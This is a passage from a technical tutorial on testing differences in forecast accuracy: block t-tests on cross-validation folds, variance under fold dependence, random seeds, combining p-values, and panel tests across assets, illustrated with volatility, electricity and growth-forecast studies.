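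| Version | Size, first design, $T=75$, $h=12$ | Size, first design, $T=1{,}000$, $h=1$ | Size, second design, $T=1{,}000$, $h=1$ | Power, first design, $T=1{,}000$, $h=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM | 16.0% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 75.1% |
| 2 blocks | 4.6% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 19.4% |
| 5 blocks | 4.5% | 6.7% | 9.6% | 56.8% |
| 10 blocks | 6.2% | 6.1% | 9.2% | 70.9% |

The block test is much more reliable than the original test for long horizons and short samples. With 1,000 one-step forecasts, it has less power and, in the second design, rejects too often with five or ten blocks. The excess rejections are likely because the rolling mean in that design moves slowly, over as many as 175 observations, so a block of 100 or 200 outcomes contains too few independent movements for its mean to be close to normal.

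The number of blocks can also change the conclusion. These are the results of cutting the twelve-value series in different ways:

| Folds | Length of each fold | t-statistic | 5% critical value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.63 | 12.71 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 4 | 9.17 | 4.30 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.55 | 3.18 | 0.038 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.94 | 2.57 | 0.032 |

Folds of four may give the largest statistic because the series has a seasonal cycle of four periods. Each fold would then cover a full cycle, so the seasonal swings would cancel and the fold means would be nearly equal.

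An analyst who tried all four versions and reported the smallest p-value would no longer have a 5% test. Ibragimov and Müller prove that any rule that gains power by choosing the number of blocks from the data will reject too often in some case their assumptions allow. Their later paper, *Inference with Few Heterogeneous Clusters* (2016), develops a test of whether the chosen grouping is suitable. The safest choice is to fix the blocks in advance, using whole years for seasonal data and making each block much longer than the forecast horizon.

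### Why folds are not independent

Walk-forward folds are linked in three ways. Their training sets overlap, the outcomes of one fold usually enter the training data of the next, and forecasts more than one step ahead share shocks across the boundary between folds.

In Ranco's study, the training window moves forward in steps of 21 days, so neighbouring folds share 168 of their 189 training days, or 89%. In all 11 folds, validation favoured leaving out a penalty term, borrowed from physics, that would have smoothed the network's volatility forecast. These 11 results are not independent, because neighbouring folds also share half their validation days.

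Fold means can be only weakly correlated even when their training windows overlap heavily. If we again compare the zero forecast with the estimated mean, now using a five-year rolling window and one-year test folds, neighbouring windows share four years, so the errors in their estimated means have a correlation of 0.8. The expected loss differences depend on the squares of these errors, which have a correlation of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. But when the two methods are equally accurate, error in the estimated mean accounts for only about 5% of the variance of a fold mean, and the rest comes from the test outcomes. The shared training data therefore add only about $0.05 \times 0.64 \approx 0.03$ to the correlation between neighbouring fold means.

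The training share is larger with longer test folds, or with learning methods whose forecasts change a lot when the training data change slightly.

### Cross-validation is harder

In ordinary cross-validation, each observation is used once for testing and in every other fold for training. With ten folds, any two training sets share 89% of their observations. The observations have no time order, so no two folds are far apart.

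Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed how this affects the standard error. Let there be $n$ independent observations in folds of size $m$. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of one loss difference, $\omega$ for the covariance between two in the same fold, and $\gamma$ for the covariance between two in different folds. The variance of the average is

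$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\gamma .$$

Small covariances can greatly increase the variance of the average. With $n = 100$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and both covariances equal to 0.01, the variance is 0.0199, almost twice the 0.01 that an analyst would get by treating the losses as independent.

Without further assumptions, no estimator of the correct variance is unbiased. The proof first shows that an unbiased estimator would have to combine squares and products of the $n$ loss differences. If the loss differences have mean $\mu$, the squares have expected value $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, products within a fold have expected value $\omega + \mu^2$, and products across folds have expected value $\gamma + \mu^2$. To match the formula above, the total weights on these three groups must be $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$. These add up to one, so the estimator's expected value is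 too large by $\mu^2$. Removing $\mu^2$ would require weights that add up to zero, so no set of weights makes the estimator unbiased.

A shared error that raises every loss difference cannot be distinguished from a higher true mean. Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits doesn't help, because it reuses the same observations. Even two-fold cross-validation has this problem, since each fold's training data are the other fold's test data.

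In simulations with 30 predictors, Bengio and Grandvalet found that the covariance between folds contributed a large part of the variance in small samples. Its contribution shrank in large samples when the data had no extreme observations. With occasional extreme observations, the covariance remained as important as the ordinary variance even with about 20 observations per parameter.

Nadeau and Bengio had earlier proposed a practical correction for independently drawn splits into training and test sets. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the $K$ results and $\bar d$ their average, the corrected statistic is

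$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{K} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}} .$$

The formula follows from assuming that every pair of results has the same correlation, equal to the share of the data used for testing. This value is a reasonable guess rather than an estimate from the data. With ten folds, the share is 0.1 and $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ is $1/9$, so the term under the square root rises from 0.100 to 0.211 and the statistic shrinks by about 31%.

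The correction doesn't suit walk-forward evaluation, where neighbouring folds share more training data than distant ones, and an expanding window changes the ratio of test to training data in every fold. The correction can even get larger as the training sets overlap less. With ten one-year test folds, it would shrink the statistic by 42% for a five-year rolling window and by 70% for a one-year window, although the one-year training sets would not overlap at all.

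Time order makes the variance easier to estimate in walk-forward evaluation. If dependence between folds fades as they get further apart in time, distant folds provide nearly independent evidence, and the analyst can estimate the variance by including enough lags or using long blocks.

### Random seeds are not extra folds

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights, so researchers often repeat it with several random seeds. The repeated runs show how much the result depends on those choices. But they all forecast the same outcomes, so they don't show how the comparison might have turned out in another period.

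Suppose the standard error of the mean loss difference is 0.10 because of the limited number of outcomes, and the choice of seed adds a standard deviation of 0.05. With ten seeds, the total standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.05^2/10} = 0.101 .$$

An average difference of 0.10 is then about one standard error from zero. A t-test that treats the ten runs as ten observations would use a standard error of $0.05/\sqrt{10} = 0.016$ and give a statistic of 6.3. Running more seeds would increase that statistic without adding evidence about other periods.

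Ranco trained each network with three seeds and averaged the results before testing. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.0008. The p-value against HAR-RV implies a much larger standard error, about 0.0036, so only more test days could have settled that comparison.

Seeds mattered far more in a study of German electricity prices. Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models*, compared models that forecast a probability distribution for each hour's price. They trained each neural network ten times and tested every run on the same data, from December 2023 to November 2024. They then ran 100 DM tests for each pair of models, one for each pairing of runs, and averaged the statistics and the p-values.

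One comparison was between a basic network and a version with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and combines 30 forecasts. The average DM statistic was 3.09 in favour of dropout, but the average p-value was 0.070. Lebedev and colleagues concluded that the difference wasn't significant. A statistic of 3.09 would normally have a one-sided p-value of 0.001. (Their p-values appear to be one-sided, since the values for the two directions add up to one.)

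The averages conflict because a few large p-values can dominate an average. If 90 pairings had p-values of 0.001 and 10 had 0.69, the average would also be 0.07.

A rough calculation from the published figures leads to a different conclusion. The average loss was 6.39 for the basic network and 5.90 for the dropout version, a difference of about 0.495. Dividing this difference by 3.09 gives a standard error of about 0.16 due to the outcomes. The standard deviations across runs were 0.286 and 0.149, which add $(0.286^2 + 0.149^2)/10 = 0.010$ to the variance of the average difference. The total standard error is then about 0.19 and the statistic about 2.6, with a two-sided p-value near 0.01. The dropout version was therefore probably more accurate for an average run.

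It is better to average each model's losses over its ten runs for every outcome, then apply one DM test to the differences between the models' averages. This compares the models' expected losses when a user trains each one once. Averaging the forecasts before computing the loss instead evaluates a combined forecast, which will often be more accurate than a typical single run.

### Why averaging p-values doesn't give a 5% test

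Averaging p-values from different folds has the same problem. Under the null hypothesis, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of several independent ones tends to be near 0.5. With four independent folds, the chance of an average below 0.05 is $0.2^4/24$, or about 0.007%. A rule that rejects when the average is below 0.05 would almost never reject, even when several folds contained moderately strong evidence.

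If all four p-values were always identical, their average would be at or below 0.05 in 5% of samples. Other forms of dependence can raise this rate. Suppose two p-values always add up to 0.1 when the first is below 0.1, and are otherwise equal. Each is still a valid p-value, but their average is at or below 0.05 in 10% of samples. The size of the rule therefore depends on how the folds are related, which the analyst doesn't know.

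In the twelve-value example, the four p-values average 0.43, but the joined test gives a p-value of 0.040. Averaging the p-values doesn't account for all four folds favouring the same forecast.

### When relative accuracy changes

The forecasts' relative accuracy may differ across folds by chance, or because one forecast really was better in some periods and worse in others. Like the ordinary DM test, a t-test on fold means treats real changes in relative accuracy as noise and so loses power.

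Suppose forecast 2's true advantage is 1 in three folds and zero in the fourth. As the folds get longer, the fold means approach 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.75 with a standard error of 0.25, so the t-statistic approaches 3.00. The critical value is 3.18, so the test would not reject even with unlimited data in each of the four folds. Ibragimov and Müller show that with seven or more folds, the test rejects once the folds are long enough if forecast 2 has the same advantage in at least half of them and none in the rest.

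Harvey and colleagues' local-average version of the DM test avoids this problem. It still tests whether the two forecasts are equally accurate on average over the whole period. In large samples, it has the correct size and the usual power of the DM test whether or not relative accuracy changes.

Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test, published in 2010, has a stricter null hypothesis: that the forecasts are equally accurate at every date. The analyst chooses a window of $w$ outcomes, moves it through the evaluation sample and computes

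$$F = \frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt{w}} \sum_{\text{window}} d_t$$

at each position, where $\hat\omega^2$ is the long-run variance estimated from the full sample. The test rejects if the largest absolute value exceeds a critical value that allows for the search over many windows. With windows covering 30% of the sample, the 5% critical value is about 3.0 instead of 1.96.

Suppose 200 loss differences have a mean of 0.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second, plus independent noise with variance 1. The overall mean is zero, so the null hypothesis of Harvey and colleagues is true. But a window of 60 outcomes within the first half has an expected sum of 30. With no lags in the variance estimate, $\hat\omega$ is about 1.12 and the fluctuation statistic is around 3.5, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that the models are equally accurate at every date. Including many lags would inflate $\hat\omega$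 and could hide the change.

A plot of the fluctuation statistic also shows roughly when each forecast was better. A researcher assessing a whole historical period can use the test of Harvey and colleagues. A forecaster choosing a method for next month should pay more attention to the recent folds, but will have fewer outcomes for judging whether the latest advantage is real or likely to last.

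## Combining results across assets or series

Many studies forecast several assets at once. With 50 stocks and 250 days, an analyst has 12,500 loss differences. A single t-test on all of them is valid only if they are independent. They rarely are, because a market-wide shock raises the volatility of most stocks on the same day, and a forecast that reacts too slowly then does badly on most of them together.

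### How much correlation between assets matters

Let $d_{i,t}$ be the loss difference for asset $i$ in period $t$. Suppose that each has variance $\sigma^2$, that any two assets' loss differences in the same period have correlation $\rho$, and that periods are independent. The variance of one period's average over $N$ assets combines $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances:

$$\text{Var}(\bar d_t) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,[1 + (N-1)\rho] .$$

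Averaging over $T$ periods divides this by $T$. The t-test on all $NT$ values uses $\sigma^2/(NT)$ instead, so it understates the variance by a factor of $1 + (N-1)\rho$. The table shows this factor and what remains of a t-statistic of 4 after correcting for it:

| Assets | Factor, $\rho = 0.05$ | Corrected t | Factor, $\rho = 0.3$ | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 3.32 | 3.7 | 2.08 |
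| 50 | 3.45 | 2.15 | 15.7 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 25.95 | 0.79 | 150.7 | 0.33 |

With a correlation of 0.3, 50 assets provide only as much information as $50/15.7 = 3.2$ independent ones, so evidence that looks overwhelming when the assets are treated as independent can become insignificant. More periods would help, but more assets would add almost nothing, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only $1/0.3 = 3.3$ independent ones.

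The relevant correlation is between the assets' loss differences, not their returns. The loss differences may be much less correlated than the returns, because a shock that raises both forecasts' losses equally cancels out of the difference. But in a large panel, even a correlation too small to notice in any single pair of assets can matter.

### Average across assets, then test

A simple fix is to average the loss differences across assets within each period and run the DM test on the resulting series of $T$ averages. If assets tend to move together, the averages vary more from period to period, which raises the standard error without the analyst having to estimate $\rho$.

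Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, show that this test allows any pattern of correlation between assets. The test still needs enough periods, and the averages must meet the DM test's usual conditions, including dependence that fades as the gap between periods grows. If assets enter or leave the sample, the changing mix can shift the mean. Training a single model on all the assets also links periods, because its estimation error affects every asset until the next refit.

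*Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with several alternatives. It distinguishes weak dependence, such as correlation between neighbouring regions that fades with distance, from strong dependence, in which common shocks affect the whole panel. As the number of assets grows, the variance of the cross-asset average goes to zero under weak dependence but not under strong dependence.

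Their first test assumes that units (assets, countries or other series) are independent. A second allows for weak dependence by giving less weight to covariances between distant units, so the analyst must supply a measure of distance. A third gives every covariance within a period full weight, which makes it algebraically the same as averaging first and then running a DM test. The table shows how often these tests, at the 5% level, rejected a true null hypothesis in simulations with 100 units:

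| Test | Weak dependence, $T=10$ | Weak, $T=100$ | Strong dependence, $T=10$ | Strong, $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes independent units | 13.5% | 11.4% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| Uses distances | 8.4% | 6.3% | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| Averages first | 10.0% | 5.4% | 8.5% | 4.7% |

The inflation factor explains the 80% rejection rate. The strong-dependence design implies an average correlation of about 0.59, so the factor is $1 + 99 \times 0.59 \approx 59$. The first test's statistic then has a standard deviation $\sqrt{59} \approx 7.7$ times too large, so its absolute value exceeds 1.96 about 80% of the time.

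With ten periods, averaging across series first leads to too many rejections, mostly because the test uses normal critical values. If the ten averages were independent and normally distributed, a 5% test of this form would reject about 9.6% of the time. For one-step forecasts, the small-sample correction removes this excess by turning the test into an ordinary t-test on the averages.

The simulations also show how little extra assets add under strong dependence. With ten periods, going from 10 to 100 units raised the power of the averaging test from 16.5% to 68.5% under weak dependence, but only from 74.5% to 79.0% under strong dependence. (The starting points differ partly because the true differences in accuracy did.)

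### Scaling decides which assets count

A plain average gives each asset's loss difference the same weight, but a few volatile assets can still decide the result because their squared errors are much larger.

Countries can contribute very unevenly to the variance of a pooled average. In Akgun and colleagues' comparison of growth forecasts by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the country results imply that the squared-error loss difference had a standard deviation about 24 times as large for Turkey as for France. Turkey's own variance therefore adds almost 600 times as much to the variance of the pooled average as France's does.

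Scaling can reverse a verdict even when nothing about the forecasts changes. Suppose two assets have measured variances of 25 and 1. Forecast 1 predicts 24 and 2, and forecast 2 predicts 22 and 1.2. Forecast 1 is better for the volatile asset and forecast 2 is better for the calm one under all three losses below, but the averages disagree:

| Loss | Forecast 1: volatile, calm | Forecast 2: volatile, calm | Averages | Better |
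|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1, 1 | 9, 0.04 | 1.00 and 4.52 | Forecast 1 |
| Squared error divided by squared variance | 0.0016, 1 | 0.0144, 0.04 | 0.501 and 0.027 | Forecast 2 |
| QLIKE | 0.0008, 0.193 | 0.0085, 0.016 | 0.097 and 0.012 | Forecast 2 |

Squared error penalises a miss of 3 on a variance of 25 far more than a miss of 1 on a variance of 1. QLIKE depends only on relative error, so it penalises the second miss much more, because that forecast is twice the actual value.

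Averaging the ratios of the two forecasts' losses is a poor solution because the result can depend on which loss is in the denominator. Under squared error, the ratio of forecast 2's loss to forecast 1's is 9 for the volatile asset and 0.04 for the calm one. The average is 4.52, which favours forecast 1. With forecast 2's loss in the denominator, the ratios are 0.11 and 25, and their average of 12.6 favours forecast 2. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. It is 0.6 with forecast 1's loss in the denominator and $1/0.6$ with forecast 2's, and both values favour forecast 2.

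A significance test is easier if the analyst divides each asset's loss differences by a fixed number, such as the average squared error of a naive forecast over the training period. The analyst can then average the scaled differences across assets in each period and run the DM test as before. Because the scale comes from training data, a crisis in the evaluation sample does not change each asset's weight in the average.

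Every choice of scaling implies a judgment about how much each asset should count. A bank that loses money in proportion to squared errors in dollars should let its largest positions dominate the comparison. A researcher asking whether a method works for a typical asset should use scaled errors or, for volatility, QLIKE. Like the loss function, the scaling should be chosen before the results are known.

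### When the average hides opposite differences

An average loss difference of zero can mean that the forecasts are equally accurate for every asset, or that each is better for half of them. Akgun and colleagues call the hypothesis of a zero average the overall null. Their stricter clustered null requires equal average accuracy within each of several groups.

To test the clustered null, the analyst averages the loss differences within each group and combines the group means in one statistic that accounts for their variances and correlations. With $G$ groups, the critical value comes from a chi-squared distribution with $G$ degrees of freedom.

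Suppose forecast 2 is better for banks by 0.2 and forecast 1 is better for utilities by 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.08. The two groups' t-statistics are $z_1 = 2.5$ and $z_2 = -2.5$. If the group means have correlation $r$, the clustered statistic is

$$\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 2r z_1 z_2}{1 - r^2} .$$

The test statistic is 12.5 if the groups are uncorrelated and 31.3 if their correlation is 0.6, compared with a 5% critical value of 5.99. Positive correlation strengthens the evidence here because common shocks push both means in the same direction and can't easily explain why they differ. If the groups are equally large, the overall average is zero, and a test of the overall null would not reject it.

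Akgun and colleagues simulated panels in which the differences in forecast accuracy were opposite in the two halves. The overall test rejected at about its nominal 5% rate even in large samples, while the clustered test detected the differences. A joint statistic that tests every asset separately requires many more periods than assets. With 50 assets and 50 periods, the estimated covariance matrix can't be inverted.

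Qu and colleagues instead propose an ordinary t-test on the group means. The test is simple, but it can't detect differences that cancel across groups, because its numerator is the average of the group means. It also assumes that the groups are independent. In their simulations with common shocks, the test at the 5% level rejected a true null 50% to 80% of the time. Transforming the group averages to remove their estimated correlation brought the rate close to 5% but somewhat reduced power.

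The clustered chi-squared test has a weakness: it must estimate a whole matrix of long-run variances and covariances. With 50 periods and strongly autocorrelated forecast errors, it rejected a true null 70% to 97% of the time. In the same setting, a test on the average across all units rejected about 25% of the time, so that test also needs the fixed-smoothing critical values or long time blocks described earlier.

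### The OECD and the IMF

Akgun and colleagues applied their tests to forecasts of next year's economic growth in 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. The OECD is forecast 1, so a positive loss difference favours the IMF. The p-values come from the version of each test that gives all covariances full weight:

| Comparison | Absolute error: mean difference | p-value | Squared error: mean difference | p-value |
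|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 countries | 0.003 | 0.92 | −0.049 | 0.84 |
| G7; other countries | 0.047; −0.011 | 0.29 | 0.054; −0.081 | 0.82 |
| Two groups chosen by an algorithm | 0.06; −0.11 | below 0.01 | 0.29; −0.80 | 0.02 |

The overall test detects no difference in accuracy between the IMF's and the OECD's forecasts. Earlier research had found that the IMF's forecast bias varied with the size of a country's economy, which was a reason to look at the G7 separately. The IMF did better for the G7 and the OECD did better elsewhere, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

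The loss differences showed strong evidence of common shocks, with six common factors, but allowing for dependence between countries mattered less than one might expect. Under squared error, the overall statistic was −0.32 assuming independent countries and −0.21 allowing for any correlation. Allowing for correlation therefore made the variance about 2.3 times as large, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.05. The shocks favoured the OECD in some countries and the IMF in others, so they largely cancelled in the average.

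The last row of the table needs more caution. That study used k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, to sort countries by their average loss differences, and then tested those same differences. This procedure will find two groups with opposite signs even in pure noise.

If the forecasts are equally accurate for each of 30 independent, equally variable series, sorting the series by the sign of their average loss difference gives two groups of about 15. Within each group, the series' averages are typically 0.8 standard errors from zero, so the group's t-statistic is about $0.8 \times \sqrt{15} = 3.1$. The clustered statistic is around 20, far above the critical value of 5.99. The reported statistics for the k-means groups, 14.9 and 7.6, are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

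*Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* also warns that ignoring the grouping step makes the test invalid, and develops tests that account for it. An analyst with enough data could instead form the groups from earlier years and run the test on later ones. Groups based on geography, industry or another characteristic fixed in advance avoid the problem.

Qu and colleagues found a more convincing difference between groups when they compared forecasts from 1990 to 2019 by the IMF and Consensus Economics, which surveys private forecasters. The IMF's inflation forecasts for the current year were significantly more accurate, mostly because of its forecasts for countries outside the advanced economies. For growth, the two were mostly indistinguishable in accuracy, except at the peak of the financial crisis in 2008, when the IMF did better.

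### Many series but few periods

Four annual forecasts for each of 100 countries give only four cross-country averages, too few for a standard DM test. Qu and colleagues recommend a t-test on those averages, based on Ibragimov and Müller's result, which also justifies the t-test on fold means. If countries are only weakly dependent, averaging over many of them makes each year's average approximately normal. The t-test also requires the years to be roughly independent.

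The method works in principle with only two periods, but then has very low power. In simulations that split longer samples into five or ten blocks of time, its size stayed close to 5% even with common shocks.

Comparing accuracy is much more difficult with a single period. Suppose forecaster 2 always predicts growth one percentage point lower than forecaster 1 does, in each of 100 countries. If forecaster 1 is unbiased, forecaster 2's expected squared error is higher by 1. Then a global recession lowers growth everywhere to two points below forecaster 1's predictions. Ignoring country-specific errors, the squared errors are 4 for forecaster 1 and 1 for forecaster 2, a difference of 3 in forecaster 2's favor in every country. If country-specific errors add independent noise of variance 1 to each forecast, a t-test across the 100 countries gives a statistic of about 6. In a boom of the same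 size, forecaster 2's squared error would have been higher by 5.

The 100 countries provide only one test of the forecasters' views about the global economy. They can still provide evidence about country-specific skill if the common shock affects both forecasts' errors equally. Write the errors for country $i$ as $e_{1,i} = \lambda_i f + u_{1,i}$ and $e_{2,i} = \lambda_i f + u_{2,i}$, where $f$ is the global shock, $\lambda_i$ is the country's exposure to it and the $u$ terms are country-specific. The loss difference is

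$$e_{1,i}^2 - e_{2,i}^2 = u_{1,i}^2 - u_{2,i}^2 + 2\lambda_i f\,(u_{1,i} - u_{2,i}) .$$

The squared shock has cancelled. If the country-specific errors are independent across countries, the remaining terms are also independent given the shock, so their average over many countries can support a test. The result applies to accuracy in that year, with that year's shock, and provides little evidence about other years.

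### Pooling losses or combining p-values

An analyst could also run a DM test for each asset and combine the p-values. The null hypothesis is then usually that the forecasts are equally accurate for every asset, not just that the average difference in loss is zero, as in a test on the pooled losses.

Correlation between assets affects this approach too. Fisher's method adds up $-2\log p$ over the assets and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. This comparison is correct only if the tests are independent. In the extreme case where 50 tests always give the same p-value, Fisher's method rejects at the 5% level whenever that p-value is below 0.288, and so rejects a true null almost 29% of the time.

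Some ways of combining p-values are valid under any dependence between the tests. The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. Another method doubles the average p-value, and the doubling corrects the problem described earlier for averages across folds. The protection against dependence lowers both methods' power to detect small differences shared by many assets.

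If ten assets' loss differences have equal variances and a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the pooled statistic is the sum of the ten DM statistics divided by $\sqrt{10 \times (1 + 9 \times 0.3)} = 6.08$.

| DM statistics | Pooled statistic | Pooled p-value | Bonferroni p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 for all ten assets | 2.47 | 0.014 | 1 |
| 5 for one asset, 0 for the other nine | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.000006 |

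Pooling the losses across assets is better at detecting a small advantage that most assets share, while a Bonferroni correction is better at detecting a large advantage in a single asset. Pooling suits a forecaster who must use one method for every asset, and separate p-values are more useful if the method can differ by asset. Two-sided p-values don't show the direction of each difference, so a significant result from combining them doesn't show which forecast is better.

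### What applied studies average

Electricity markets often set all 24 hourly prices for a day in one auction, so the hourly forecasts form a natural panel. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), a review, points out that running a separate DM test for each hour shows which forecast is better at which hour. To test average accuracy over the day, the analyst can average each day's 24 loss differences and test the resulting daily series.

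*Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) also reduces each day to a single value before running the DM test, on 730 days of data, but it adds up the signed forecast errors instead of the losses, so errors in different hours can cancel. If forecast 1 is 10 too high for twelve hours and 10 too low for the other twelve, its daily error is zero. If forecast 2 is 1 too high in every hour, its daily error is 24. Forecast 1 wins, although its average absolute hourly error is ten times as large. The test is suitable for someone who cares only about the day's average price, but not for a battery operator who buys in cheap hours and sells in expensive ones.

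Cai, Li and Wang (2025), in *Electricity Market Predictability*, averaged losses over days rather than assets before testing. They forecast a single series, Singapore's daily wholesale price, from 2018 to 2023. For the DM test, they averaged the daily loss differences within each month and used a Newey–West standard error for the monthly series. The test therefore has 72 observations instead of about 2,200. Because they refitted their models monthly, the days in each month also share estimation error, which the averaging combines into one observation. By this test, all their machine-learning models beat the simple benchmarks at the 1% level.

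In *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model*, Tshisikhawe, Sigauke and colleagues (2026) added a correction for each of 19 South African weather stations to a standard time-series forecast. The correction lowered the root mean squared error from 1.715 to 1.416 for forecasts made one to ten days ahead from five starting dates. DM tests at the ten separate horizons gave statistics between 0.99 and 3.40, and four were significant at the 5% level, but a pooled test over all stations and horizons gave 6.44, with a p-value below 0.001.

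The paper doesn't describe any adjustment for correlation, and its numbers suggest there was none. The p-values at each horizon match a t distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, as if the 19 stations were independent observations. The ten statistics add up to 20.2. Dividing by $\sqrt{10}$, which would be correct if the horizons were independent too, gives 6.4, almost exactly the pooled result.

A station's results at different horizons are unlikely to be independent, because the model adds the same correction to its forecasts at every horizon. If the horizons were perfectly correlated, the pooled statistic would be only about 2.0. If the correlation were 0.5 between horizons at the same station, 0.1 between stations at the same horizon, and 0.05 (the product of the two) when both differ, the variance would be $(1 + 9 \times 0.5)(1 + 18 \times 0.1) = 15.4$ times as large as under independence,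 and the statistic would fall to 1.6.

The correction may well be useful, since it lowered the error at every horizon and at all but one station. But the five starting dates cover only five widely separated episodes of weather. A safer test would average the loss differences over all stations and horizons for each starting date and run a t-test on the five averages, with a critical value of 2.78. More starting dates would strengthen the evidence far more than more stations would.

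## Reading significance thresholds, win–loss counts and many comparisons

Many studies summarise a comparison across assets by counting wins, as in "our model wins on 35 of 50 stocks". A win can mean that the model's forecast had the lower average loss on an asset, or only that its loss was significantly lower. Some papers also count assets with no significant difference as ties.

### Three counts and what they leave out

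Yao, Chi and Gao (2026), in *Structured SDEs for Realized GARCH*, report enough to separate the three counts. They built a volatility model in which the variance measured from intraday prices feeds into the next forecast, and compared it with a version without this feedback on 17 stock indices. They ran DM tests at the 10% level:

| Loss | Full model has lower average loss | Full model significantly better | Restricted model significantly better | No significant difference |
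|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLIKE | 14 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Squared error | 13 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Absolute error | 17 | 13 | 0 | 4 |

The full model won on almost as many indices under squared error as under QLIKE, but only two of those wins were significant, compared with 11 under QLIKE. If the two versions were equally accurate on every index, 17 two-sided tests at the 10% level would produce 1.7 rejections on average. If the indices were also independent, three or more rejections would occur in about a quarter of samples, so the three under squared error (two wins and one loss) are unremarkable.

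A count of assets with lower average loss, like a count of fold wins, ignores the size of each difference and its standard error.

Counting significant differences accounts for the standard error but ignores how large the differences are, and the count depends heavily on the length of the sample. In the first section's power example, a 5% test detected a true difference of 0.10 about 52% of the time, and 98% of the time with four times as many outcomes. If 50 assets all had that true difference, the longer sample would raise the expected count from 26 to 49 with no change in the forecasts.

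The count of non-significant differences mixes precise estimates near zero with estimates too noisy to interpret. For example, it includes both a difference of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.01 and a difference of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.20. In *Sentiment-Aware Stock Price Prediction with Transformer and LLM-Generated Formulaic Alpha*, Chen and Kawashima (2025) found no significant difference between two neural networks, the Transformer and the Informer, and concluded that their performance was comparable, but a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that by itself.

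### How many wins could chance produce?

Suppose forecast 2 has the lower average loss on 35 of 50 assets. If each forecast had an even chance of winning on every asset, and the assets were independent, the expected number of wins would be 25, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.25} = 3.54$. The 35 wins are $(35-25)/3.54 = 2.8$ standard deviations above the expected number, which gives a p-value of 0.005.

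Suppose wins are coded as 1 and losses as 0, and these indicators have a correlation of 0.3 between any two assets. The variance of the win count is then 15.7 times as large, by the formula used earlier for pooled losses, and the standard deviation is 14.0. The same 35 wins are only 0.7 standard deviations from 25, with a p-value of 0.48. If the average loss differences are normally distributed, a correlation of about 0.45 between them produces a correlation of 0.3 between wins.

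Counts of significant results have a similar problem. With 50 independent assets and equally accurate forecasts, 5% tests produce 2.5 rejections on average, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{50} = 92\%$. If the test statistics have a correlation of 0.3, the average is still 2.5, but false rejections tend to occur in the same samples. The chance of at least one falls to about 80%, while in roughly 5% of samples a common shock raises the expected number above seven. A researcher who finds eight significant results among 50 correlated assets therefore can't rule out chance by comparing eight with 2.5.

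### Evidence on either side of a threshold

Two-sided p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 provide nearly the same evidence, although a table that marks significance at the 5% level with asterisks would show one result as a success and the other as a failure. The p-values correspond to differences of 2.05 and 1.88 standard errors. If the true difference equaled the estimate in each case, a repeat of the study with new data and the same sample size would be significant at the 5% level about 54% of the time in the first case and 47% in the second.

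For the same reason, a significant result for asset A and a non-significant one for asset B don't show that forecast 2's advantage differs between them. Suppose the advantage is 0.20 on A and 0.12 on B, each with a standard error of 0.08. The t-statistics are 2.5 and 1.5, so only the first is significant. But the gap between the two advantages is 0.08, and if the estimates are independent, its standard error is $0.08\sqrt{2} = 0.113$ and its t-statistic is 0.7. To claim that the advantage is larger on A, an analyst must test the gap itself. If the assets are observed over the same dates, this means subtracting one series of loss differences from the other and testing the mean.

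Researchers make the same mistake when they compare two models by testing each against a shared benchmark. If model A beats the benchmark significantly and model B doesn't, A may still be no better than B. Subtracting one loss differential from the other cancels the benchmark's loss and leaves the difference in loss between A and B, which an ordinary DM test can test directly.

### A study with 800 tests per model

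*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine foundation models with eight econometric ones. A time-series foundation model is a neural network that has been trained on a large collection of series from many fields and can forecast a new series without being trained on it. The data covered 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts, with forecasts 1, 5 and 22 trading days ahead.

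Brini ran a DM test between every pair of models on each asset, which gave each model $50 \times 16 = 800$ tests at each horizon. A model's win rate is the share of these tests in which it had a significantly lower QLIKE loss at the 5% level. The table shows some of the one-day-ahead results. Log-HAR, the main benchmark, is a regression of log volatility on its averages over the past day, week and month. HAR uses volatility itself, and HAR-J uses variance and adds a term for price jumps. The last column refers to the model confidence set, a procedure explained below that removes models the data show to be inferior.

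| Model | Type | Average ratio of its loss to Log-HAR's | Win rate | Assets with the model in the confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Time Mixers (TTM) | Foundation | 0.984 | 45.4% | 100% |
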